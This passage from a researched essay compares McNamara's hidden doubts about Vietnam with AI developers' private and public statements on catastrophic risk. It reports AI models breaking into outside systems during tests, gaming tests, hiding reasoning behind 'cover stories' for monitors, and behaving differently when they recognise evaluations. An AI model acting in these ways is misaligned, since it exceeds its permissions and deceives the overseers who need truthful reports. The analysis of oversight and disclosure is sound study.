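The early writers relied heavily on memoranda. Basha i Novosejt's 2019 book and the Taubmans' 2025 biography of McNamara also draw on McNaughton's diary and other private records, and Basha i Novosejt's uses White House recordings as well. Both books show that McNamara's doubts were deeper than his memoranda suggest, which is further evidence against the picture of him as a naive optimist who trusted his statistics.

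If the secretary of defense wanted to withdraw in April 1966 and never plainly told the President, that also weakens Gelb and Betts's claim that the system considered every view. Johnson had heard the case for withdrawal from George Ball, but everyone expected Ball to make it, and it would have carried more weight coming from the man who ran the war.

The newer books agree with McMaster that McNamara was not candid enough, but they describe him differently. McMaster portrays an overconfident man who pushed his own strategy on the President. Basha i Novosejt portrays one who thought a defense secretary should supply and control the forces for a strategy that the President and the State Department had chosen, and who therefore kept his objections to himself. The Taubmans put more weight on ambition. In the excerpt that Bunk published, they describe him as "driven by a lust to succeed in the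 president's eyes" and horrified by the deaths. An official could be both dutiful and ambitious, and either trait would have given McNamara a reason to stay quiet.

Basha i Novosejt also challenges Arendt's claim that a myth of American omnipotence lay behind the war. She finds that Kennedy and McNamara worried about the dollar and the cost of forces abroad, and that their plans for Vietnam up to 1963 reflected a sense of vulnerability. Arendt's statement that the Eisenhower administration was the last to recognise such limits now looks wrong.

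Some of the new evidence has limits. In a late oral history interview, McNamara doubted that he had ever expected the United States to win a military victory in the ordinary sense. But in October 1963 he told Kennedy that the military campaign would be complete by the end of 1965. Either he meant something unusual by victory or he had forgotten how hopeful he once was. McNaughton's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, but it covers 1966 and 1967. It therefore cannot establish what McNamara believed in July 1965, when he recommended the large build-up.

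McNaughton's diary does help explain what the troops were for. He recorded that he and McNamara had hoped each new deployment would give the United States the strength to strike a compromise, while Rusk kept aiming for the enemy's "total capitulation". McNaughton also told McNamara that one of his greatest errors was to keep recommending troops as bargaining leverage when the government was not bargaining. So the two men who wrote much of the pessimistic record were sending soldiers to support negotiations their government was hardly pursuing. Under Ellsberg's rules, the President's advisers can disagree about what they are fighting for, as long as each has a reason to recommend the next step.

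## What AI developers and their staff say about risk in private and in public

Historians were still revising their view of McNamara in 2025 because they had gained access to private records such as McNaughton's diary. No internal archive like the Pentagon Papers exists for the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, outsiders know what executives, employees and companies have said in public, and what some employees have told reporters anonymously. They cannot read what a safety team writes to its chief executive, so they cannot compare it with the company's public statements, as McNamara's memoranda can be compared with his press statements.

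Outsiders can compare what a company tells different audiences, and compare its official statements with what its employees say in their own names. At the leading developers, most people who speak publicly, whether for the company or for themselves, agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. They differ on how likely that is and how close anyone is to preventing it.

### Executives' estimates and reassurances

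Some heads of AI companies have estimated the chance of disaster. Most of the figures below appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites the last figure, which comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

| Who | Position | Estimate | Of what |
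|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, a rival developer | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Typical respondent, 2022 | Machine-learning researcher | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome |

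These are personal judgements about different things. Amodei's words to Axios could cover disasters that most people would survive, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent and treats it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Axios noted that people inside a lab can say 10 percent to mean that they are extremely uncertain about an unprecedented technology. But even a rough number is more than the public got about Vietnam in November 1965, when McNamara told Johnson there was an even chance of a stand-off but gave reporters no estimate.

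The same executives have also been reassuring, and their emphasis has changed over time. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only specific harm he named was disruption to jobs. By November 2026 he was publicly promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Without private records from those years, outsiders cannot tell whether Altman changed his mind twice as the evidence changed or told investors, customers and legislators what suited the company at each stage.

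Amodei has also moved between hope and warning. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how good life with advanced AI could be. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In the same essay he criticised people who had warned about AI in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction and had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

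Other executives dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to meet him in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg did not want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. General Abrams had a similar worry in 1967 about how reporters would interpret a higher enemy count. But Abrams was withholding a figure that he gave in his own message, whereas nothing in Metz's account suggests that Zuckerberg privately shared Musk's fears.

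The clearest inconsistency among executives is between what they say and what their companies do. Early in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. Two days later, Nolan reports, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki also thinks that more capable AI will be needed to make later systems safe, which gives him a reason to support both slowing development and training the new model. He has explained this reasoning in public.

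### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and about 1,400 by September. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would improve too quickly for people to understand the new systems or keep them under control. They added that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such work.

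Company leaders signed the letter alongside their staff. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed and added that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", a very different view from the one Zuckerberg expressed in 2016. The equivalent in the 1960s would have been a joint public letter from McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and a thousand of their subordinates warning that the war might be slipping out of their control.

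But people who disagree about the size of a danger can sign the same letter only if it is mild enough for all of them. The signatories did not mention extinction, give a probability or ask anyone to slow down yet. Some were much blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might fail to keep up with development. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of testing what AI could do. Someone who read only the letter would have underestimated how worried these people were, but they had posted their stronger views on the same web page.

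### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon worked on training AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September he announced on social media that he was resigning. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and he accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

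Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people within days. Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him, which made the post harder to dismiss as one man's opinion. Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that above 10 percent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

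Samuel Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models' thinking. Posting in a personal capacity, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

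The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, who also thought the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, expected people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment. If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die".

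Anthropic itself was more restrained. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been transparent that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The phrase "unprecedented risks" is accurate, but it could describe mass unemployment as easily as extinction, and few people would infer from it what Hubinger had written.

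Anthropic's staff were already worried in 2023, three years before the company sold shares. The *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose spent time there that year and found that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Roose compared himself to a food writer who visits a fashionable restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff want to talk only about food poisoning. His first-hand account matches what Hubinger and Marks wrote.

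Hubinger and Marks made these statements in public while leading teams. According to Ellsberg, nobody on Johnson's staff could have said anything comparable in public and kept his superiors' trust. The posts are good evidence of what Hubinger and Marks believe, but weaker evidence of what others believe. Hubinger's "we" and Marks's "AI developers" are generalisations, and both men work closely with other safety researchers. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought the mood at OpenAI was different.

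### Anthropic's prospectus

A company must file a prospectus, or S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and it is legally liable for misstatements in it. Anthropic filed its S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and published it on 26 October. Journalists had been looking forward to it since Hubinger's post. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) speculated about how the lawyers would describe a risk to civilisation.

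ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length the filing's main passage on catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. They were concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies do not develop and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic considered the danger greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems, or if the systems were replicated or operated with a high degree of autonomy.

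Anthropic was more direct about how it might lose control. It wrote that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour. It also disclosed that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it, or introduce flaws into the training of later models.

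Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes related warnings. Anthropic wrote that an error in current models could spread to their successors and compound in ways that "may be difficult to detect or remediate". It also wrote that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". Outside the prospectus's list of risks, it added that misaligned systems could corrupt institutions' decisions or cause large-scale harm through actions that their users and operators could neither see nor understand.

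Perhaps the most important admission is Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". Nolan reports that the company gave this warning because its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. MACV never published a comparable warning about its body count. If Anthropic's tests become less reliable, their results will give investors, regulators and its own executives less reason to feel reassured.

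The table sets these passages beside what Hubinger and Marks had written seven weeks earlier.

| Subject | Staff in September | Prospectus in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | "We" (Hubinger); senior people most of all (Marks) | People inside and outside the company |
| Chance of extinction | Over 10 percent in ten years, in Hubinger's opinion | No figure in the main passage on existential risk |
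| Ability to align advanced AI | No plan yet for superintelligence; no reliable method | Safeguards are "incomplete"; ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Models that broke into outside systems during tests | Nobody had asked them to do this (Marks) | Four models did so; no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks |
| Why the company keeps building | Commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals | Its success depends on having the best models |

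The two accounts of the break-ins are compatible. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills, and the models attacked real companies' systems while trying to complete the test. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case from the filing in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Marks stressed that no one had told the models to attack those companies, while Anthropic stressed that the models had no aims of their own. A reader who saw only Marks's account would be more alarmed than someone who saw both, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's would be less alarmed.

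*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows AI developers, accuses the company of downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and that it treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The filing's wording supports him, since "Concerns have been raised" commits Anthropic only to the claim that some people are concerned, while Hubinger had written that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone.

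Other readers were struck by how much Anthropic disclosed. Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the disclosures as unusually exhaustive. Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. By Axios's count, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600.

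Length is poor evidence of candour, though. The next longest section on Axios's chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no extinction risk to disclose. Lawyers add pages to protect their clients, and a short alarming passage is easy to miss among warnings about data centres and key staff. Anthropic's specific disclosures are better evidence. It reported the break-ins, admitted that people had already got around its safeguards, and wrote that its most capable models had shown the ability to meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

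Both readings are partly right. Anthropic told investors about the kinds of danger its staff worry about, but not how likely some of them think those dangers are. McNamara did something similar in October 1966, when he truthfully told reporters that military progress had exceeded his expectations, but not how low those expectations had been. His expectations were secret, however, whereas Amodei had given his odds to journalists and Hubinger's estimate was among the most widely reported statements of the year. An investor who relied on the prospectus alone could still have missed both.

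It is hard to know whether the September posts changed the filing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quoted the existential warning on 29 September, four weeks before publication but three weeks after Coxon resigned. Comparing the filing with the confidential draft from June would show whether the phrase "within our organization" was there before Hubinger made the point hard to leave out.

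Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic downplayed how much money it would give up for safety. If so, it made itself sound less cautious to investors than it does elsewhere. He takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do too. Within a month, a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

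### Anonymous accounts in November

On 24 November, after Anthropic had gone public, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the closest thing to an inside account of the two companies. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates there, who said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article reported that internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. It also reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

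The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

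Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. In the remarks Axios reported, neither spokesperson denied that the debates were taking place.

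The most alarming technical claim was already partly public, since Anthropic had told investors in October that its models were getting better at concealing their behaviour. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment may decline and that systems could act harmfully on their own, while Axios's sources described models that people were already struggling to control. If the sources were right, some employees already saw a problem that the companies were mostly describing to customers and legislators as a future one. But the sources may have been describing newer models than the ones Anthropic's lawyers had in mind.

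Because the report's sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many of them work on safety, how many still work at the companies, or how many people "many employees" refers to at firms with thousands of staff. People who are alarmed also have more reason to contact a reporter than people who are not. The sources disagreed with each other, too. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

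The sources' complaint about executives also seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees worry more. Marks may have meant senior researchers, while the sources meant the people who decide on releases. Or the executives may be just as worried but more willing to take the risk, which a subordinate could easily mistake for ignorance. In 1967 some people who saw only Johnson's public confidence would have called him out of touch, though he had received McNamara's gloomy memoranda.

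### Google DeepMind on AI that speeds up AI research

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave two accounts within two months of how much AI was helping it build better AI. In October it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a long safety and security report on a new model. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026), the report found that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

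On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

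Read on its own, the October report suggests that self-improvement had hardly begun, while the interview suggests that it was well under way. The two statements could both be true, because the report addressed whether progress was faster than before, and Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had contributed to it.

As an invented example, suppose human work alone used to raise the index by 10 points a quarter. The remaining problems get harder, so the same people would now raise it by only 6 points on their own, and AI tools add the other 4. The index still rises by 10 points a quarter, with no acceleration, even though AI is a major factor, responsible for 40 percent of the gain.

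The statements also cover different periods and different kinds of speed. Three of the four models came out after the October report, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The figures on programming show that one measure may be a poor guide to another. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 to 91 percent. But people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 percent of changes, and growth in the capability index did not speed up. Code written by AI is an input to research, much as approved hamlet programmes were an input to pacification, and the amount of it is weak evidence of results.

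The two accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon. It was the first of the four models, and the October report attributed its extra improvement to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the whole run of releases. Each account also suited its audience, since a finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a safety report and AI that builds better AI is good publicity for a company that sells AI. These are reasons to ask Google how it calculates the index and what it thinks progress would have been without AI tools, but they are not enough to show that anyone at Google told the public something they did not believe.

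### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Many critics suspect that developers talk up the danger rather than hide it, either to make their technology seem powerful enough to be worth buying or in the hope that frightened legislators will write rules that shut out smaller competitors. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" shortly before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the sale must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims.

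The commercial argument has some merit. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. In the prospectus, its founders presented the company as a way to help the world avoid AI's dangers. The State of AI, a publication on the industry, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, because it set the company apart from its rivals. The commercial argument predicts that wording will become more cautious once it carries legal liability, and the prospectus was more cautious than Hubinger, but lawyers would also soften a sincere warning.

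Several facts count against the idea that the fear is invented. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he still thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction is "not unreasonable". The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave their answers before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product. Until at least 2024, most heads of the largest technology companies played down the risk, which they would have had little reason to do if talk of extinction were simply good for business. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.

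The September warnings were also risky for Anthropic. They led Sacks to call for a halt to the share sale and Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development, and they increased support for a proposed ban on superintelligence. Anthropic might have wanted to cause a little fear as marketing, but it is unlikely to have wanted a bill that would stop its work.

Some critics accuse Anthropic of fighting regulation, which complicates the regulatory version of the charge. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a post that accuses the company of lobbying against mandatory safety plans, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while publicly presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The post also claims that Anthropic quietly weakened its own safety policy. These are hostile accounts of complicated negotiations,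 and a company can object to one bill while sincerely wanting another. But if these accounts are accurate, Anthropic's public warnings went further than its support for rules, which fits poorly with a plan to frighten legislators into regulating.

People can be sincere about AI risk and still be wrong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", though he was not a neutral judge, because his department was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Staff who discuss extinction every day with like-minded colleagues may persuade one another of the danger, as officials in Saigon sometimes persuaded one another that they were winning.

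The available evidence therefore gives more reason to think the warnings are sincere than that they are accurate. It is also consistent with a company believing in the danger while profiting from talking about it, and emphasising it more to recruits than to investors. Some warnings are specific enough to check. In September 2026 Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. "Could be capable" is loose wording, but by September 2027 outsiders should have a much better idea of whether he was exaggerating.

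## How a gap could arise at an AI developer

Even without internal records, outsiders can look at AI developers for the pressures that kept official doubts about Vietnam from the public. Most of those pressures have some counterpart at a developer. AI staff also stand to make money from their company's shares, a strong pressure that had no real equivalent in McNamara's Pentagon.

### Test scores and models that recognise tests

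The American command in Saigon counted bodies because there was no front line to show who was winning. AI developers have a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they want to know how it will behave in millions of tasks that nobody has tried yet, but they can only count its failures on tests.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will attack something it has no permission to attack. In the launch post for GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI reported that an older model without its usual safeguards had done so 48 percent of the time, and Astra 0 percent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model on its capability and safety tests, gives a longer account. Six days after publishing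 the card, OpenAI added caveats that a reader who remembered only the 0 percent would miss. It said that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and advised weighing the results against the failures that remained, the signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring.

Commanders in Vietnam were tempted to exaggerate body counts, and an AI team can similarly be tempted to train its model for the test. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI warned of this in a report for the State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) explains that developers who know the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and that it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove the behaviour. One person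 with "direct knowledge" of an unnamed company thought it was doing this. That is a single anonymous judgement from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about any developer today.

Models can also spoil a test by recognising it. Enthoven's analysts found in 1967 that the enemy usually decided when to fight, so American casualty reports partly measured how much the enemy was willing to risk. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test than it does in use, its scores have a similar flaw. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models spot tests, points out that the error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it can tell it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences.

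Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from its awareness of being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that it needed more realistic tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a more direct experiment by OpenAI and Apollo. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they inserted reasoning about being tested.

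Other results are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it did not, but the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

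If test recognition caused the 15-point difference, tests could considerably understate how often a model behaves unsafely in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of its test episodes and never in real use. Its measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 31.5 percent, halfway between 24 and 39, while its rate in use would be 39 percent. Developers cannot fix this just by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model's awareness of tests "significant, and not always verbalized".

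### A 10 percent estimate on its way to the public

In 1965 the American ambassador in Saigon cut the worst news from a gloomy assessment before cabling it to Washington. At an AI developer, bad news could get lost even if nobody tried to hide it.

Suppose the safety team at an AI company gives a new model 1,000 tasks designed to tempt it into breaking into other people's systems. The new model never does, though the previous one did 20 times. The team still estimates a 10 percent chance of a serious failure (a break-in that does lasting damage outside the company) in the first year after release. In 300 of the runs, the model writes that it might be in a test, and customers will give it about a million similar tasks. The team thinks better monitoring would lower the chance to 7 percent.

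The clean test result and the 10 percent are compatible. If the model fails once in every ten million tasks, the chance of at least one failure in a million tasks is about 10 percent, while the chance of seeing one in 1,000 test runs is 1 in 10,000.

| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The team's memo | No break-ins in 1,000 runs; 300 mentions of a test. We estimate a 10 percent chance of serious failure in the first year (range 3 to 25), or 7 percent with better monitoring. Two of the six of us would delay the release. | Doubts that team members kept to themselves |
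| One-page summary for executives | No break-ins in 1,000 runs, compared with 20 for the last model. Some signs of test recognition. Remaining risk is low but not negligible. We recommend better monitoring. | Both estimates, the range, the million tasks and the two people who would delay |
| Executives' decision | Release with better monitoring. The model did better than its predecessor, and a rival will have an equivalent within weeks. | The signs of test recognition, and the team's view that some risk would remain |
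| Public system card | We observed no break-ins in 1,000 tests, compared with 20 for the previous model. We have added monitoring and consider the remaining risk acceptable. | The role of the rival in the decision, and the fact that anyone estimated the risk at all |

Nobody in this chain has written anything false, and each had an ordinary reason for the wording. The person who wrote the summary had one page, and may have thought "10 percent" sounded too precise for a group's judgement. But one executive may take "low" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. The executives had to decide whether to release the model, so they compared it with the one already on sale. They may also have assumed that monitoring would remove most of the risk, since nobody told them the risk would only fall from 10 percent to 7. Whoever wrote the card reported the tests and the decision accurately.

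A customer who reads the card will probably assume the company considers a serious break-in very unlikely. Many customers would act differently if they knew that the company's own experts put the chance at 7 percent, so omitting that estimate is misleading. Adding one sentence that gives the estimate and explains how the team reached it would fix most of the problem.

Comparing a model with the previous one can also mislead because a model that fails less often may still be more dangerous, since people trust it with more and it can do more harm when it does fail. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but wrote that it also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, as hugobowne notes in *Section 4a*, a summary of the card. Quoting only one of these statements would give the wrong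 impression. Nolan reported in September that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were denying any inherent conflict between capability and safety, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

Outsiders can check only the last step of such a chain, where one public document summarises another. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. The system card gave the same comparison but added that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. The announcement was less alarming than the card, but readers could find the card through it, whereas McNamara's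 listeners in October 1966 had no fuller account to consult.

### Fear of a less careful rival

McNamara stayed in office partly because he believed he was holding back the generals. In September, Coxon and Marks both described AI developers making a similar argument, that if a careful company stops, a less careful competitor will build the same thing. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI was already training a stronger model. The American government makes the same argument about China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

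The argument depends on whether the careful company replaces its rival or only joins it. In an invented example, the careful company's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 10 percent chance. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 10 percent. If both build their models, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5 percent. For building its model to be no riskier than dropping out, the careful company would need about a 47 percent chance of keeping the rival's model from being built. It could also lower the risk by discovering safety methods that the rival adopts, or raise it by making the rival hurry.

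Someone who accepts the argument also has a reason to reassure the public. If customers who hear about a flaw will move to a less careful company, keeping quiet about it can seem like the safe choice. If this conjecture about motives is right, we should expect a developer to be frank about dangers that the whole industry shares and slower to reveal its own problems.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits this pattern. Its leaders signed the July letter and wrote openly about the dangers of the race. But its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company reportedly knew about this for months and did not disclose it until independent researchers did. A less suspicious explanation is that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, as Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted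 in September. By early October OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity and alerted more than 100 organisations, which a company intent on concealment would be very unlikely to do.

### Staying to keep a voice

James Thomson thought officials kept quiet about Vietnam because they wanted to remain effective. Gladstone's interviews suggest that AI staff were reasoning the same way in 2024. Jeremie Harris, the company's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people who raised concerns had also considered going public, but thought they would probably lose their influence over key decisions if they did.

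Some left because they could no longer make themselves heard from inside. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most tasks as well as people. When he resigned in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Two months earlier, Fortune (2024) had quoted another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, describing a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He thought the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered fit to publish. If he was right, OpenAI was losing some information before anyone wrote the public version, much as the US embassy in Saigon did when Ambassador Nolting refused to sign off on gloomy cables.

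OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the end of September 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. Balesni called this a pretext. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with the investigators. Wang said the company fired her over an executive's email account, which she had once used for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to disconnect.

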